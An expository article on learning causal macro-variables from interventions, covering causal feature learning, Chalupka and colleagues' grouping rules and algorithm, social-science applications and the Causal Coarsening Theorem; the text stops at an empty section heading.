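# Learning causal macro-variables from interventions on black-box systems

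## Micro-states, macro-variables and interventions

A causal macro-variable is a quantity, such as the temperature of a room, that leaves out most of the detail of a system but still lets people predict what will happen if they change it. To learn such a variable, an experimenter puts the system into some of its many possible states, records what follows, and works out which differences between states affect the outcome. The subject draws on machine learning and the theory of causal inference. Its early examples were images and recordings of neurons, and researchers have since applied the same ideas to artificial neural networks.

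### Variables that someone has already chosen

Causal inference usually begins with a table whose columns are variables that someone has already chosen, such as smoking and lung cancer. The methods help a researcher decide which variables influence which. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* that most work on causality assumes the variables are given, and that deciding what to measure takes a good deal of prior knowledge. The assumption does little harm where researchers know their subject well.

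It does more harm when the raw data are pixels, neural recordings or activations (the numbers a neural network's units compute when processing an input). A photograph consists of millions of pixel values, and hardly any single pixel has a notable effect. Some pattern across the pixels matters, but nobody may know which one. Brain imaging has the same difficulty. Scanners measure thousands of tiny regions, which researchers cluster into larger ones before studying how those affect each other. In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes asks whether such clusters mix together parts of the brain that do different things, and notes that standard causal discovery algorithms do not generally address this question.

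Experiments can build in the same guess. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2015) describes a study in which neuroscientists showed patients with electrodes in the amygdala, a region deep in the brain, pictures of whole faces, partly hidden faces, or single features such as an eye or a mouth. The researchers then sorted the neurons by whether they responded selectively to whole faces. Each type of picture reflects a hypothesis about what the neurons respond to. If they respond to something that doesn't match the division into these types, the experiment may never reveal it.

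*Causal representation learning* is the broad term for attempts to learn the variables themselves from data. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) compares this to an earlier change in AI, when machine learning removed the need for people to supply a program's symbols in advance.

### Micro-states and partitions

A *micro-state* is one fully detailed state of the system, such as the position and velocity of every molecule in a room or the value of every pixel in an image. Even a 10-by-10-pixel black-and-white image has 2¹⁰⁰ possible micro-states, or about 10³⁰.

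A *macro-variable* is a variable whose values are groups of micro-states. The micro-state of the molecules in a room determines the room's temperature, but countless micro-states give the same temperature, and for many purposes it does not matter which of them the room is in. *What is Causal Feature Learning?*, the documentation of CFL, a software package for this kind of analysis, gives the example of an air conditioner with a thermostat, which switches on at a certain temperature however the individual molecules are moving.

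Grouping micro-states in this way produces a *partition*, a division of a set into non-overlapping groups that leave nothing out. Any function f of the micro-state defines a partition in which x₁ and x₂ are in the same group exactly when f(x₁) = f(x₂). Chalupka (2017), in *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation*, gives the weather pattern El Niño as an example. Under the definition used there, El Niño is present when the surface of a certain part of the Pacific is more than 0.5°C warmer than normal, which sorts every possible map of sea temperatures into one of two groups. Conversely, labelling the groups of any partition yields a variable, so searching for a macro-variable is equivalent to searching for a partition.

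Merging groups gives a *coarsening* of a partition, and splitting them gives a *refinement*. If one thermometer reads whole degrees and another reads tenths, the finer scale refines the coarser one. In a physical example from Shalizi and Moore's *What Is a Macrostate?*, a description of a fluid by its local densities refines a description by averages over the whole fluid. Two partitions can also be incomparable, meaning that neither refines the other, as when images are sorted by brightness and by whether they contain a face. Different sets of measurements can also yield the same partition. For an ideal gas with a fixed number of molecules, pressure and volume together pick out the same groups as temperature and entropy.

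Which partition is right depends on the outcome of interest. Chalupka argues that a grouping of Pacific wind patterns chosen to explain sea temperatures would generally have to change if the outcome were average income in the United States.

### Seeing and setting

A falling barometer is a good sign of rain, but pushing the needle down by hand does not make it rain. Air pressure affects both the needle and the weather, so the two are correlated even though neither causes the other. Air pressure is here a *confounder*, a hidden common cause, and because of it the chance of rain given that someone *sees* a low reading differs from the chance given that someone *sets* one. The needle can still affect other things, and *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) remarks that seeing it may well cause a person to pack an umbrella.

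More passive observation does not necessarily show what causes a correlation. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of the correlation between the number of storks and the human birth rate in European countries. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or something like economic development might drive both. Without further assumptions, all three explanations are compatible with the same observations of the two quantities.

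A *structural causal model* makes the distinction precise. It consists of a set of variables and, for each variable Xᵢ, an equation

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ),

where PAᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ and Uᵢ for random influences that the model leaves unexplained. The sign := marks an assignment. The equation holds however the causes came by their values, whether naturally or because someone set them. An intervention on a variable deletes its equation and puts a constant in its place. In the barometer's case, one equation computes the needle's position from air pressure and another computes rain from air pressure. Setting the needle replaces the needle's equation and leaves the equation for rain untouched, so the chance of rain stays as it was.

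Chalupka and colleagues apply the same idea to whole images. A *micro-level manipulation*, man(i), sets the system to micro-state i from outside without directly changing anything else. Suppose that i is an image, T is an outcome such as whether a neuron fires, and H is a hidden cause that may affect both. Then

P(T | i) = Σₕ P(T | i, h) P(h | i) for an image that merely occurs, and

P(T | man(i)) = Σₕ P(T | i, h) P(h) for an image that the experimenter sets.

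The formulas differ only in their last factor. An image carries information about the hidden cause when that cause produced it naturally, but not when the experimenter put it in place.

In their running example, one hidden coin toss decides whether an image contains a vertical bar, and another decides whether it contains a horizontal bar. The horizontal bar makes the neuron more likely to fire. The vertical bar itself has no effect, but the hidden event that produces it (say, a tree nearby) also makes the neuron more likely to fire. For illustration, let the chance of firing be 0.10 at baseline, with a horizontal bar adding 0.50 and the hidden event adding 0.30.

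| The image contains | Chance of firing when the image merely occurs | Chance of firing under man(i) |
|---|---|---|
| neither bar | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| a vertical bar only | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| a horizontal bar only | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| both bars | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The vertical bar is a useful predictor in observational data, because the chance of firing is 0.30 higher when it is present, whether or not there is a horizontal bar. But painting a vertical bar into an image has no effect on firing. The right-hand column has only two distinct values, one for images with a horizontal bar and one for images without. These two groups form the *causal partition* of the images, which puts micro-states together exactly when setting either has the same effect.

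### Constitution is not causation

According to Chalupka and colleagues, the horizontal bar causes the neuron to fire, but the pixels constitute the bar, as atoms constitute a table, rather than causing it. They count a relation as causal only if one side can be changed, at least to some extent, without changing the other. A person can move a barometer's needle without changing the air pressure, but nobody can remove the bar from an image without changing any pixels. If an experimenter changes the pixels and the bar disappears, its disappearance is therefore not a causal effect of the change. A similar restriction rules out treating a quantity X and its double, 2X, as two separate causal variables, since one is defined in terms of the other.

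An experimenter therefore cannot set "presence of a horizontal bar" directly, so intervening on a macro-variable needs its own definition. The *macro-level intervention* do(C = c) sets the macro-variable C to the value c by carrying out man(i) for some micro-state i with C(i) = c. In the example, the experimenter can use any image with a horizontal bar, and the neuron fires with probability 0.75 whichever one they choose. If the macro-variable were badly chosen, the probability would depend on the image, and the intervention would be an *ambiguous manipulation*. The 2014 definition was stricter than the one Chalupka and colleagues adopted a year later, because it also required the new image to leave other macro-variables, such as the presence of a vertical bar, unchanged.

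### What makes the box black

A system is a *black box* here if an experimenter can set its states and record the outcomes but does not know the mechanism connecting them. For example, an experimenter studying how a neuron responds to pictures chooses the picture, counts the spikes, and has to show the same picture many times to estimate the probability of firing.

An artificial neural network is an unusual member of this class because its engineers can read and overwrite every internal activation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, contrast this with weather, brains and economies, where nobody can measure or manipulate the fine detail with perfect precision. They add that in one sense people already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, because its weights and activation functions account for everything it does. The network is a black box only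 in that it lacks an explanation in variables a person could understand.

Full access to a system does not guarantee that standard analytical tools will recover its high-level properties. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, cite a 2017 study in which Jonas and Kording applied the standard tools of neuroscience to a microprocessor. The chip was fully observable and had a modular design, but the tools failed to recover its meaningful high-level properties. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) describes a different approach, common in work on neural networks, in which researchers propose a high-level model and check whether the network implements it. This can confirm or refute a proposed set of variables, but researchers have to come up with the variables first.

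### Grouping states and grouping variables

Finding macro-variables can mean either grouping the states of a single variable that has very many states, or grouping many variables into fewer.

A simulation by Chalupka and colleagues helps to distinguish grouping variables from grouping states. It contains 100 neurons. Half of them tend to fire in a joint pulse when the image contains a horizontal bar, and to fall into a 30-hertz rhythm when it contains a vertical one. The other half ignore the image. Dividing the neurons into a responsive and an unresponsive population groups variables. Dividing the possible recordings into those with a pulse, those with a rhythm, those with both and those with neither groups states. A researcher who knows exactly which fifty neurons respond may still not know to look for a pulse. The method that Chalupka and colleagues propose groups states directly. It treats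 an entire recording as one variable with an enormous number of values, and it works even after they shuffle the order of the neurons.

The two tasks are separate steps in the formal definitions. Méloux and colleagues use one map to assign each low-level variable either to a high-level variable or to a remainder that the explanation leaves out. They then use a further map for each high-level variable to determine its value from the joint state of the low-level variables assigned to it. Geiger and colleagues likewise break abstraction down into dropping variables, merging variables and merging values.

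Many familiar summaries merge both variables and states, which is probably why people confuse the two operations. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) contains a theorem on replacing a long list of variables W₁, …, Wₙ in a linear model with their average. Averaging merges the n variables into one, and it also merges states, since many different lists of numbers have the same average.

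Grouping variables normally puts each low-level variable in only one group. Geiger and colleagues consider this a shortcoming for neural networks, where a single unit may help represent several concepts. Grouping states allows several macro-variables to depend on the same low-level variables. For example, the brightness of an image and the shapes in it define different partitions of the same set of images, and both depend on the same pixels.

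### Where the ideas came from

The idea of defining states by what follows from them comes from computational mechanics, a theory of patterns in time series that James Crutchfield and others had been developing since 1989. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) consider a process that produces a sequence of symbols, and put two histories into the same "causal state" exactly when both give the same probabilities for every possible future. They prove that no simpler grouping of histories predicts the future as well. They note that they use "causal" in a weak sense, meaning only that one kind of event regularly follows another. The theory doesn't include interventions, so a barometer's past readings could help define a causal state because they predict rain, even though they don't cause it.

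In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), the philosophers of science Spirtes and Scheines studied interventions on variables that are functions of other variables, such as total cholesterol, which combines two kinds of cholesterol. Theories of causal inference had generally assumed that the effects of setting a variable don't depend on how it is set. Spirtes and Scheines showed that for variables like total cholesterol, the effects can depend a great deal on how the variable is set. They examined what one can still safely infer from data containing such variables, but did not offer a way to construct better ones.

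Krzysztof Chalupka, Pietro Perona and Frederick Eberhardt combined the two lines of work in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, circulated in 2014 and published in 2015. They applied the grouping rule of computational mechanics to the results of interventions and allowed for confounders. Erik Hoel and colleagues had compared micro-level and macro-level causes in a similar model in 2013, but they assumed that all their data came from interventions, so they did not need to distinguish observing a state from setting it. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* required the researcher to name the outcome in advance. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, at the end of 2015, removed that requirement and grouped the micro-states of both the cause and the effect. Chalupka later described the programme, known as *causal feature learning*, as the first attempt that Chalupka knew of to construct causal variables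 from scratch within the framework of causal graphical models.

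## Grouping micro-states that have the same effect

The causal partition rests on a single comparison between micro-states. If i₁ and i₂ are two micro-states that an experimenter can set, they belong to the same group exactly when

P(j | man(i₁)) = P(j | man(i₂)) for every outcome j.

Chalupka and colleagues first stated this rule for a single yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a neuron fires. Two images then belong to the same group if the neuron is equally likely to fire after an experimenter sets the image to either one, so measuring this probability for one image gives it for the whole group. With more than two outcomes, the probabilities of all of them have to match. Two images that produce the same average number of spikes still belong to different groups if the number varies more for one image than for the other.

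### Three switches and a lamp

Suppose a panel has a lamp and three switches, a, b and c. The lamp lights with probability 0.9 if a and b are in different positions and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Switch c has no effect. An experimenter who knows none of this can try each of the panel's 2³ = 8 micro-states repeatedly and count how often the lamp lights in each.

| Switch a | Switch b | Chance of light with c off | Chance of light with c on |
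|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| off | on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| on | off | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| on | on | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The eight experiments yield only two different values, so the causal partition has two groups of four. The macro-variable is "a and b differ", and the experimenter did not have to think of it beforehand.

Testing the switches one at a time could easily miss it. If all settings of the other two switches are equally common, the lamp lights half the time when a is on and half the time when a is off. The same is true of b and c, so a researcher who kept only switches with an average effect would discard all three. Yet flipping a always raises or lowers the chance of light by 0.8, depending on b. The grouping rule detects this because it compares complete states. However, the experimenter has to try every state, and a panel with twenty switches would have more than a million.

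Each state also needs repeated trials, since the lamp is unreliable. Hoeffding's inequality gives a safe number. It puts a ceiling of 2exp(−2nt²) on the chance that the frequency observed in n independent trials misses the true probability by t or more. For eight states, the chance that at least one frequency misses by that much is at most 16exp(−2nt²). Setting this to 0.05, for 95% confidence in all eight at once, gives

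n = ln(320) / 2t².

If the experimenter knows that every state has a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, each frequency only has to fall on the correct side of 0.5. Then t = 0.4, and 19 trials per state are enough, or 152 in total. If the two probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45, t would be 0.05 and each state would need 1,154 trials, or 9,232 in total. The number of trials grows with the inverse square of the gap between the probabilities, so a gap one-eighth the size requires about 64 times as many. An experimenter who knows only that the probabilities of different groups differ by at least 0.8 has to compare the frequencies with each other, and needs 73 trials per state instead of 19.

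The number of trials needed per state grows slowly with the number of states. For black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, the same calculation with a gap of 0.8 gives 229 trials per image. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ such images, too many to test individually, so a method that works on images has to estimate the effects of most of them from experiments on others.

### Grouping the outcomes as well

In many experiments the outcome, such as a neural recording, is as detailed as the cause. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* adds a matching rule for this case. Two outcomes j₁ and j₂ belong together exactly when

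P(j₁ | man(i)) = P(j₂ | man(i)) for every micro-state i.

The probabilities P(j | man(i)) can be arranged in a table with a row for every micro-state i of the cause and a column for every outcome j. One rule merges identical rows and the other merges identical columns. Chalupka and colleagues call the variable that labels the groups of rows the *fundamental cause*, C, and the one that labels the groups of columns the *fundamental effect*, E. On the switch panel, C indicates whether a and b differ, and E indicates whether the lamp is lit.

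They prove that C and E form the coarsest description from which one can recover the whole table without loss. The recovery is simple. Write n(e) for the number of outcomes in group e. Then

P(j | man(i)) = P(E = E(j) | do(C = C(i))) / n(E(j)).

The small table of groups gives the total probability of j's group. Dividing this total by the number of outcomes in the group gives the probability of j, because the rule groups outcomes only if they are equally likely. The calculation also requires knowing which group each micro-state belongs to.

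A finer partition would also reproduce the table, but with redundant groups, while a coarser one would not reproduce it. Merging two values of C puts micro-states with different effects in the same group, which makes an intervention on that group ambiguous. If two values of E are merged, dividing the total probability equally within the new group gives the wrong probabilities for at least one intervention. A researcher interested in only part of the effect may still prefer coarser, "subsidiary" variables, but these lose some of the causal information.

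Half of the theorem concerns *sufficient statistics*, summaries of a sample that keep everything in it that bears on an unknown quantity. Suppose that an experimenter carries out the same manipulation many times. All the outcomes in a group are equally likely, so the probability of the whole sample is

p₁^N₁ × p₂^N₂ × … × p_M^N_M,

where p_m is the probability of any single outcome in group m and N_m is the number of times that outcomes from the group occurred. The sample matters only through its group labels, so E is sufficient. Chalupka and colleagues do not make the same claim about C. The experimenter chooses the interventions, and treating them as a random sample would require a probability distribution over them, which the theory leaves open.

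### Outcomes in a fixed ratio

Requiring equal probabilities makes the rule for outcomes stricter than necessary for some purposes. Suppose that when the lamp lights, it glows red two-thirds of the time and blue one-third of the time, regardless of the switch settings. Red has probability 0.6 and blue 0.3 if a and b differ, compared with 0.067 and 0.033 if they match. Each colour is therefore nine times as likely when the switches differ. Someone who starts from even odds and sees only the lamp should be 90% confident that the switches differ after seeing either colour.

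By Bayes' rule, two outcomes carry the same information about the cause if the ratio of their probabilities is the same for every micro-state. But the grouping rule keeps red and blue apart because their probabilities, 0.6 and 0.3, differ. It would merge them if the two colours were equally common. The number of effects therefore depends on how often the lamp shows red relative to blue, which the switches do not affect.

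This does not refute the theorem about lossless recovery, because a description that merged red and blue could not reproduce the exact probabilities unless it also recorded the two-to-one split. But the split is the same under every intervention, so a person who wants to know what the switches do can leave it out. It is a stronger objection to the claim that E is the *minimal* sufficient statistic. The proof of that claim treats the probabilities of different groups of outcomes as separate unknowns, whose ratio could take any value. If the only unknown is which micro-state someone set, the ratio of red to blue is a known constant and the proof fails. A partition that merges outcomes whose probabilities are in a fixed ratio is then coarser than E and still sufficient.

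### The algorithm

An experimenter can fill in the table by counting when there are eight switch settings, but image data usually contain each image only once, with a single outcome. Algorithm 1 of *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* starts from N such pairs, (i₁, j₁) to (i_N, j_N), where the experimenter chooses each i and each j is the outcome that follows.

1. A density-estimation routine learns a function that gives an approximate P(j | man(i)) for any image and any outcome. Chalupka and colleagues leave the choice of routine to the user. In their own experiment they compressed the data with autoencoders, neural networks that learn to rebuild their input from a shorter code, and then used kernel density estimation, which treats each data point as evidence about the points near it.

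2. The algorithm computes an effect vector for each image, which lists the estimated probabilities of all N recorded outcomes after that image. It also computes a vector for each outcome, listing its estimated probability after each of the N images. An image that occurred with just one outcome now has estimates for all of them.

3. A clustering routine groups images with similar vectors, and then does the same for outcomes. Nobody knows the correct number of groups at this stage, so it is safer to allow too many. The implementation used a Dirichlet process mixture model, which chooses the number of clusters itself.

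4. The algorithm counts how often each cluster of outcomes follows each cluster of images, and merges clusters with similar results. These frequencies pool many data points, which should smooth out errors in the original density estimates. The implementation merged clusters when a measure of the difference between their distributions fell below a threshold. Chalupka and colleagues add that there are usually so few clusters left by this point that the best solution in practice is to merge them by hand.

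5. Two classifiers learn to predict the group labels, one from images and the other from outcomes. They extend the partitions to images and outcomes outside the data.

The clustering may split one true group of outcomes into a large cluster and a small one. The small cluster is less probable after every image, so its vector is a scaled-down copy of the large cluster's, and the two don't look alike even though the clusters should be merged. Chalupka later dealt with this by dividing each vector by its sum before comparing them. But this removes any constant factor, whatever its source, so it would also merge the red and blue outcomes of the lamp. The later version of the algorithm therefore uses a looser rule for merging outcomes than the definition does.

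### Bars and neurons

Chalupka and colleagues tested the algorithm on their simulated population of 100 neurons, whose activity follows equations that mimic cortical neurons. A horizontal bar causes the pulse and a vertical bar causes the 30-hertz rhythm, each with probability 0.8. The two mechanisms work independently, which gives four causes and four effects:

| The image contains | Neither response | Pulse only | Rhythm only | Both |
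|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither bar | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a horizontal bar only | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| a vertical bar only | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| both bars | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

They generated 10,000 images, 2,500 for each row of the table, with bars in varying positions and random noise in the pixels. For each image they simulated one recording, averaged it over 10-millisecond windows, and shuffled the order of the neurons. The algorithm received only the images and the shuffled recordings.

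The initial clustering produced more than four clusters on each side, and one recording cluster contained both recordings with only a rhythm and some that also had a pulse. Two of the image clusters consisted mainly of images with a vertical bar, and merging joined them because similar recordings followed both. The final four groups of images and four groups of recordings were pure, and the estimated probabilities were very close to the true ones.

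The neurons that ignore the image made the task harder, because half the time they fired in a strong rhythm. A method that groups recordings by how they look would split each of the four true effects in two, depending on whether the rhythm was present. Algorithm 1 instead compares recordings by how their probabilities vary from image to image. The rhythm occurs half the time whatever the image, so it doesn't affect this comparison, and the algorithm merges recordings that differ only in the rhythm.

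If the distractors had been rhythmic nine times out of ten instead of half the time, recordings with the rhythm would have been nine times as common as recordings without it, after every image. Comparing raw frequencies would then separate the two kinds of recording, whereas dividing each vector by its sum would merge them, as with the coloured lamp. Even with an even split, individual recordings with the same response will rarely be equally likely, because the neurons' random activity makes some patterns more common than others. Taken literally, the definition would therefore yield far more than four effects. It yields four only if outcomes count as equivalent when their probabilities stay in a fixed ratio across images.

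Chalupka illustrates the difference from ordinary clustering with points scattered evenly over four separate squares, two on the left and two on the right. Most clustering methods would find four clusters, but causal feature learning finds a single group on each axis because the horizontal position doesn't help predict the vertical position. On real data about Pacific winds and sea temperatures, causal feature learning with four groups identified El Niño and its cold counterpart, La Niña, with high precision. K-means, a standard clustering method, never exceeded that precision with 4 to 16 clusters. The winds were observed rather than set by an intervention, so the groups are predictive but not necessarily causal.

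The simulation shows that the algorithm can recover the right groups under favourable conditions. The effects were strong, the four types of image were equally common, and every bar was either present or absent. Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge that they could design such an ideal set of images only because they already knew which features mattered.

### What the algorithm needs

The density estimates have to be smooth. The algorithm can learn about an image from experiments on other images only if similar images tend to have similar effects, and the same goes for outcomes. The switch panel violates this assumption. Each setting has three nearest neighbours, which differ from it by one switch, and two of them belong to the opposite group. Averaging the neighbours would give an estimate of 0.37 for settings whose true probability is 0.9, and 0.63 for settings whose true probability is 0.1.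 The experimenter can avoid the problem by testing all eight states, but nobody can test every possible image.

Smoothness also conflicts with the theory, in which effects jump abruptly at the border between two groups. Chalupka expects mistakes near these borders and found some in a simulated study of how colour affects the electrical conductance of skin. The colour wheel had four true groups, each covering 90 degrees. Chalupka first asked for six clusters, intending to merge some later, and one ran from about 160 to 190 degrees, across the true border at 180. Merging cannot repair this error because it never splits a cluster. The final result had the correct number of colour groups, with slightly misplaced borders, but it also had a small spurious group of skin responses between the two real ones.

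The system must also have reasonably few groups. If every micro-state has a slightly different effect, the causal partition puts each one in its own group and simplifies nothing. Temperature is an awkward case because there are infinitely many temperatures, and each can have a different effect. Chalupka recommends checking beforehand whether a small number of discrete states could at least approximate the system.

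Even familiar macro-variables may not satisfy the rule exactly. Chalupka points out that the motion of the molecules near an air conditioner's sensor triggers it. Someone could in principle switch it on by speeding up those molecules and slowing down others, without changing the room's average temperature. One could neglect such arrangements because they are extraordinarily improbable, but that would require a softer criterion, since the definition requires every micro-state in a group to have the same effect.

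The groups the algorithm finds also depend on the choice of stimuli. If none of the images in the simulation had contained a vertical bar, the algorithm would have found two causes and two effects, and nothing in its output would have revealed the omission. The classifiers can only sort new images into existing groups, so they cannot add a group for a feature that was missing from the experiment. Chalupka and colleagues recommend as broad a range of stimuli as is reasonable. They also assume that the measurements are detailed enough to distinguish states with different effects. If two such states produce identical measurements, no grouping of the measurements can separate them, and it is an open question what the algorithm would produce.

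### Averages in place of distributions

Estimating a whole probability distribution over images or maps takes a lot of data. *Unsupervised Discovery of El Nino Using Causal Feature Learning* (2016) replaced this step with ordinary regression, which predicts the average outcome for each micro-state. The algorithm then clusters the micro-states by these averages. Regression is much easier because the function f that minimises the expected squared error (Y − f(X))² is the conditional average of Y given X, which standard neural networks can learn.

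The shortcut of comparing averages can merge states that the definition separates. Suppose one setting of a dimmer always gives a brightness of 50, while a faulty setting gives 0 or 100 with equal probability. Both average 50, so the shortcut groups them together despite their different effects. The 2016 paper uses it anyway, on the grounds that this risk is smaller in practice than the risk of failing to learn a high-dimensional distribution at all. For a single yes-or-no outcome coded as 1 or 0, the average equals the probability of "yes", so the shortcut loses no information.

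Jenna Kahn and Iman Wahle wrote the software package CFL (2022), which is licensed only for non-commercial use. It takes one data set of causes and one of effects and returns a group label for each data point, and a trained model can also label new data. According to CFL's *Some Notes on Conditional Density Estimators (CDEs)*, the package estimates averages and then clusters them. The software does not check where the data came from. The groups approximate the causal partition if an experimenter set the causes at random, but confounders may have shaped the groups if the causes were only observed.

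### An application to social science

Most of the early tests used simulations, in which the researchers knew the right answer. In *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025) tried the method on three datasets about people. They started from a dispute over whether attributes such as race, gender and age can be causes in the usual sense, because they are closely tied to so many of a person's other characteristics. Some theorists have proposed treating these attributes as macro-variables. It is an empirical question whether one can build such variables from real data without grouping together people whom an intervention affects differently.

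Many social outcomes, such as income, are continuous. Huang and colleagues therefore divide the range of outcomes into bins and group two micro-states if they give the same probability for every bin. This makes the definition usable and lets them extend an earlier theorem that connects the causal partition to passive observation, but the grouping ignores differences within a bin.

Their clearest result comes from the National Supported Work programme, an American job-training scheme that assigned people to training at random. Each micro-state consisted of a person's age, years of education and whether they received training, and the outcome was the change in their income. With two groups, the algorithm separated mostly younger, trained people from mostly older, untrained people. Education affected the grouping only with three or four groups. Below the age of about 20, many untrained participants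 were in the same group as trained ones, while at older ages the groups separated trained and untrained people more clearly.

Such a pattern suggests that the training had different effects on different people, since it made a difference only at ages where trained and untrained people belong in separate groups. To check this, Huang and colleagues fitted a conventional regression that allowed the effect of training to differ between participants above and below the average age. The effect was $2,889 larger for the older participants (standard error $1,126, p = 0.01). The estimated effect was about $2,480 for the older participants and −$410 for the younger ones, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero.

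The regression supports the groups, but it is not an independent test because it used the same participants as the clustering, which had already suggested that age mattered. Training was randomly assigned, but age and education were not, so differences between age groups may reflect other things that vary with age, such as work experience. Huang and colleagues stress that this use of the method requires random assignment, because otherwise a difference in who received training could be mistaken for a difference in its effect.

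The groups also depended on the number of bins. With two groups, using 10 bins hardly changed the results. With four groups, the original analysis had found one made up entirely of untrained people, but this group disappeared with 10 bins. Huang and colleagues tried 13 different numbers of bins between 10 and 435, and the group appeared only with 218 and 435. They suggest that more bins make the group more likely to appear, and that randomness in the algorithm explains why it was sometimes missing. The evidence for this trend is weak, because the group appeared only twice and was missing at all four bin counts tested between 218 and 435.

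The second data set came from an experiment that gave 3,347 people a free subscription to the liberal *Washington Post*, the conservative *Washington Times*, or neither. The outcome was an index of political attitudes, with higher values for more conservative views. Here Huang and colleagues used the algorithm to compress the participants' background characteristics, including age, gender, voting history and party preference, into between 3 and 12 groups. They then estimated the effects of the newspapers while controlling for the groups instead of the original characteristics. The estimates for the *Post* ranged from −0.065 to −0.074, with p-values between 0.12 and 0.17. Those for the *Times* were close to zero, with p-values above 0.8, and one of the five was negative.

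Huang and colleagues interpret the signs of the effects as evidence that each paper moved its readers towards its own politics. The results do not support that conclusion, because none of the effects is statistically significant and the sign for the *Times* depends on the number of groups. The original study found no significant effects either. However, a few groups can replace a longer list of characteristics and give similar results for the *Post*.

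The third data set covered 11,348 American census tracts and a score for historical "redlining", the practice of marking neighbourhoods as risky for mortgages. Between 2010 and 2020 the score rose in 487 tracts. These changes were not assigned at random, so Huang and colleagues matched the tracts to others that were similar in 2010 on nine characteristics, including income, unemployment and racial composition. A rise in the score was associated with an increase of 0.0028 in the proportion of families below the poverty line (standard error 0.0128) and a fall of $22,599 in the median house value (standard error $14,928), neither of which is significant. The algorithm did not divide the tracts mainly by whether their score had risen, which is what one would expect if the rise had little effect. Matching can balance only measured characteristics, so a hidden confounder could still have influenced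 these groups.

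## Reducing the number of experiments

Algorithm 1 used 10,000 simulated experiments to recover four groups of images. On a real neuron or population, that many interventions may be slow, expensive or impossible, while passive observations are often plentiful. Passive data alone cannot rule out confounding, but they can indicate which micro-states an experimenter needs to test, which sometimes reduces the number of interventions to a handful.

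### Grouping by prediction

The *observational partition* puts two micro-states i₁ and i₂ together exactly when

P(j | i₁) = P(j | i₂) for every outcome j.

This rule is the same as the one for the causal partition, except that it uses observation instead of man(i), so a researcher can learn the observational groups by running Algorithm 1 on passive data. In the earlier example of the bars and the neuron, each of the four kinds of image predicts a different chance of firing, so there are four observational groups but only two causal ones.

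Chalupka and colleagues define the *spurious correlate*, S, as the variable that separates observational groups within a causal group. In the example, S is the presence of a vertical bar. They prove that C and S together predict the outcome as well as the whole image does, and that no variable with lower entropy (a measure of how much information a variable carries) can do so.

Removing S does not remove all the confounding. Suppose an image can only be all black or all white, and a hidden cause affects both the image and the outcome. Both partitions will usually have the same two groups, so S is not needed. But the chance of the outcome given a black image can still differ from the chance after someone sets the image to black. Even when passive data yield the right groups, measuring their effects requires an intervention.

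### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

In the bars example, the causal partition merges observational groups and never splits one. This holds for almost all probability distributions, according to the *Causal Coarsening Theorem* of Chalupka and colleagues. The exceptions have measure zero, which means they take up no volume in the space of possible distributions, just as a curve takes up no area in a square. The theorem assumes that the variables are discrete and that the outcome does not feed back on the micro-state.

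The proof considers two images, i₁ and i₂, that have different effects. The theorem fails for this pair only if both images predict the outcome equally well. For each state h of the hidden cause, write aₖ(h) for P(T | iₖ, h), bₖ(h) for P(iₖ | h) and p(h) for P(h). Setting the two predictions equal and clearing the fractions gives

Σₕ a₁(h)b₁(h)p(h) × Σₕ b₂(h)p(h) − Σₕ a₂(h)b₂(h)p(h) × Σₕ b₁(h)p(h) = 0.

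The left side is a polynomial in the probabilities that define the model. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set with zero volume, so one case where the left side is nonzero is enough. Since the images have different effects, a₁(h) and a₂(h) differ for some hidden state h. If that state has probability 1, the left side becomes b₁(h)b₂(h)(a₁(h) − a₂(h)), which is nonzero as long as both images can occur in that state. There are finitely many pairs of images, so the exceptions for all pairs together also have zero volume.

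An exception requires an exact coincidence. In the bars example, suppose the horizontal bar and the hidden event each add 0.30 to the baseline chance of 0.10.

| The image contains | Chance of firing when the image merely occurs | Chance of firing under man(i) |
|---|---|---|
| neither bar | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| a vertical bar only | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| a horizontal bar only | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| both bars | 0.70 | 0.55 |

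In passive data, all images with a single bar now fall into one group, although only half of them contain the bar that matters. Neither partition refines the other. The appendix to *Visual Causal Feature Learning* contains a similar case with three micro-states, and another in which the causal partition is strictly finer than the observational one. Chalupka and colleagues had to tune the probabilities carefully to construct the second case.

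Many causal discovery algorithms rely on a related assumption called *faithfulness*: if two variables are statistically independent, this is because of the causal structure, not because two effects happen to cancel out. Christopher Meek showed in 1995 that almost all distributions compatible with a causal graph are faithful to it, and the proof of the coarsening theorem extends his technique. Both results are weaker in practice because near-coincidences, unlike exact ones, take up a nonzero volume of the space of distributions. If the hidden event added 0.31 instead of 0.30, the two kinds of single-bar image would have probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40. By Hoeffding's inequality, a researcher would need about 88,000 observations of each kind to be 95% sure of telling them apart.

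### An error in the original statement

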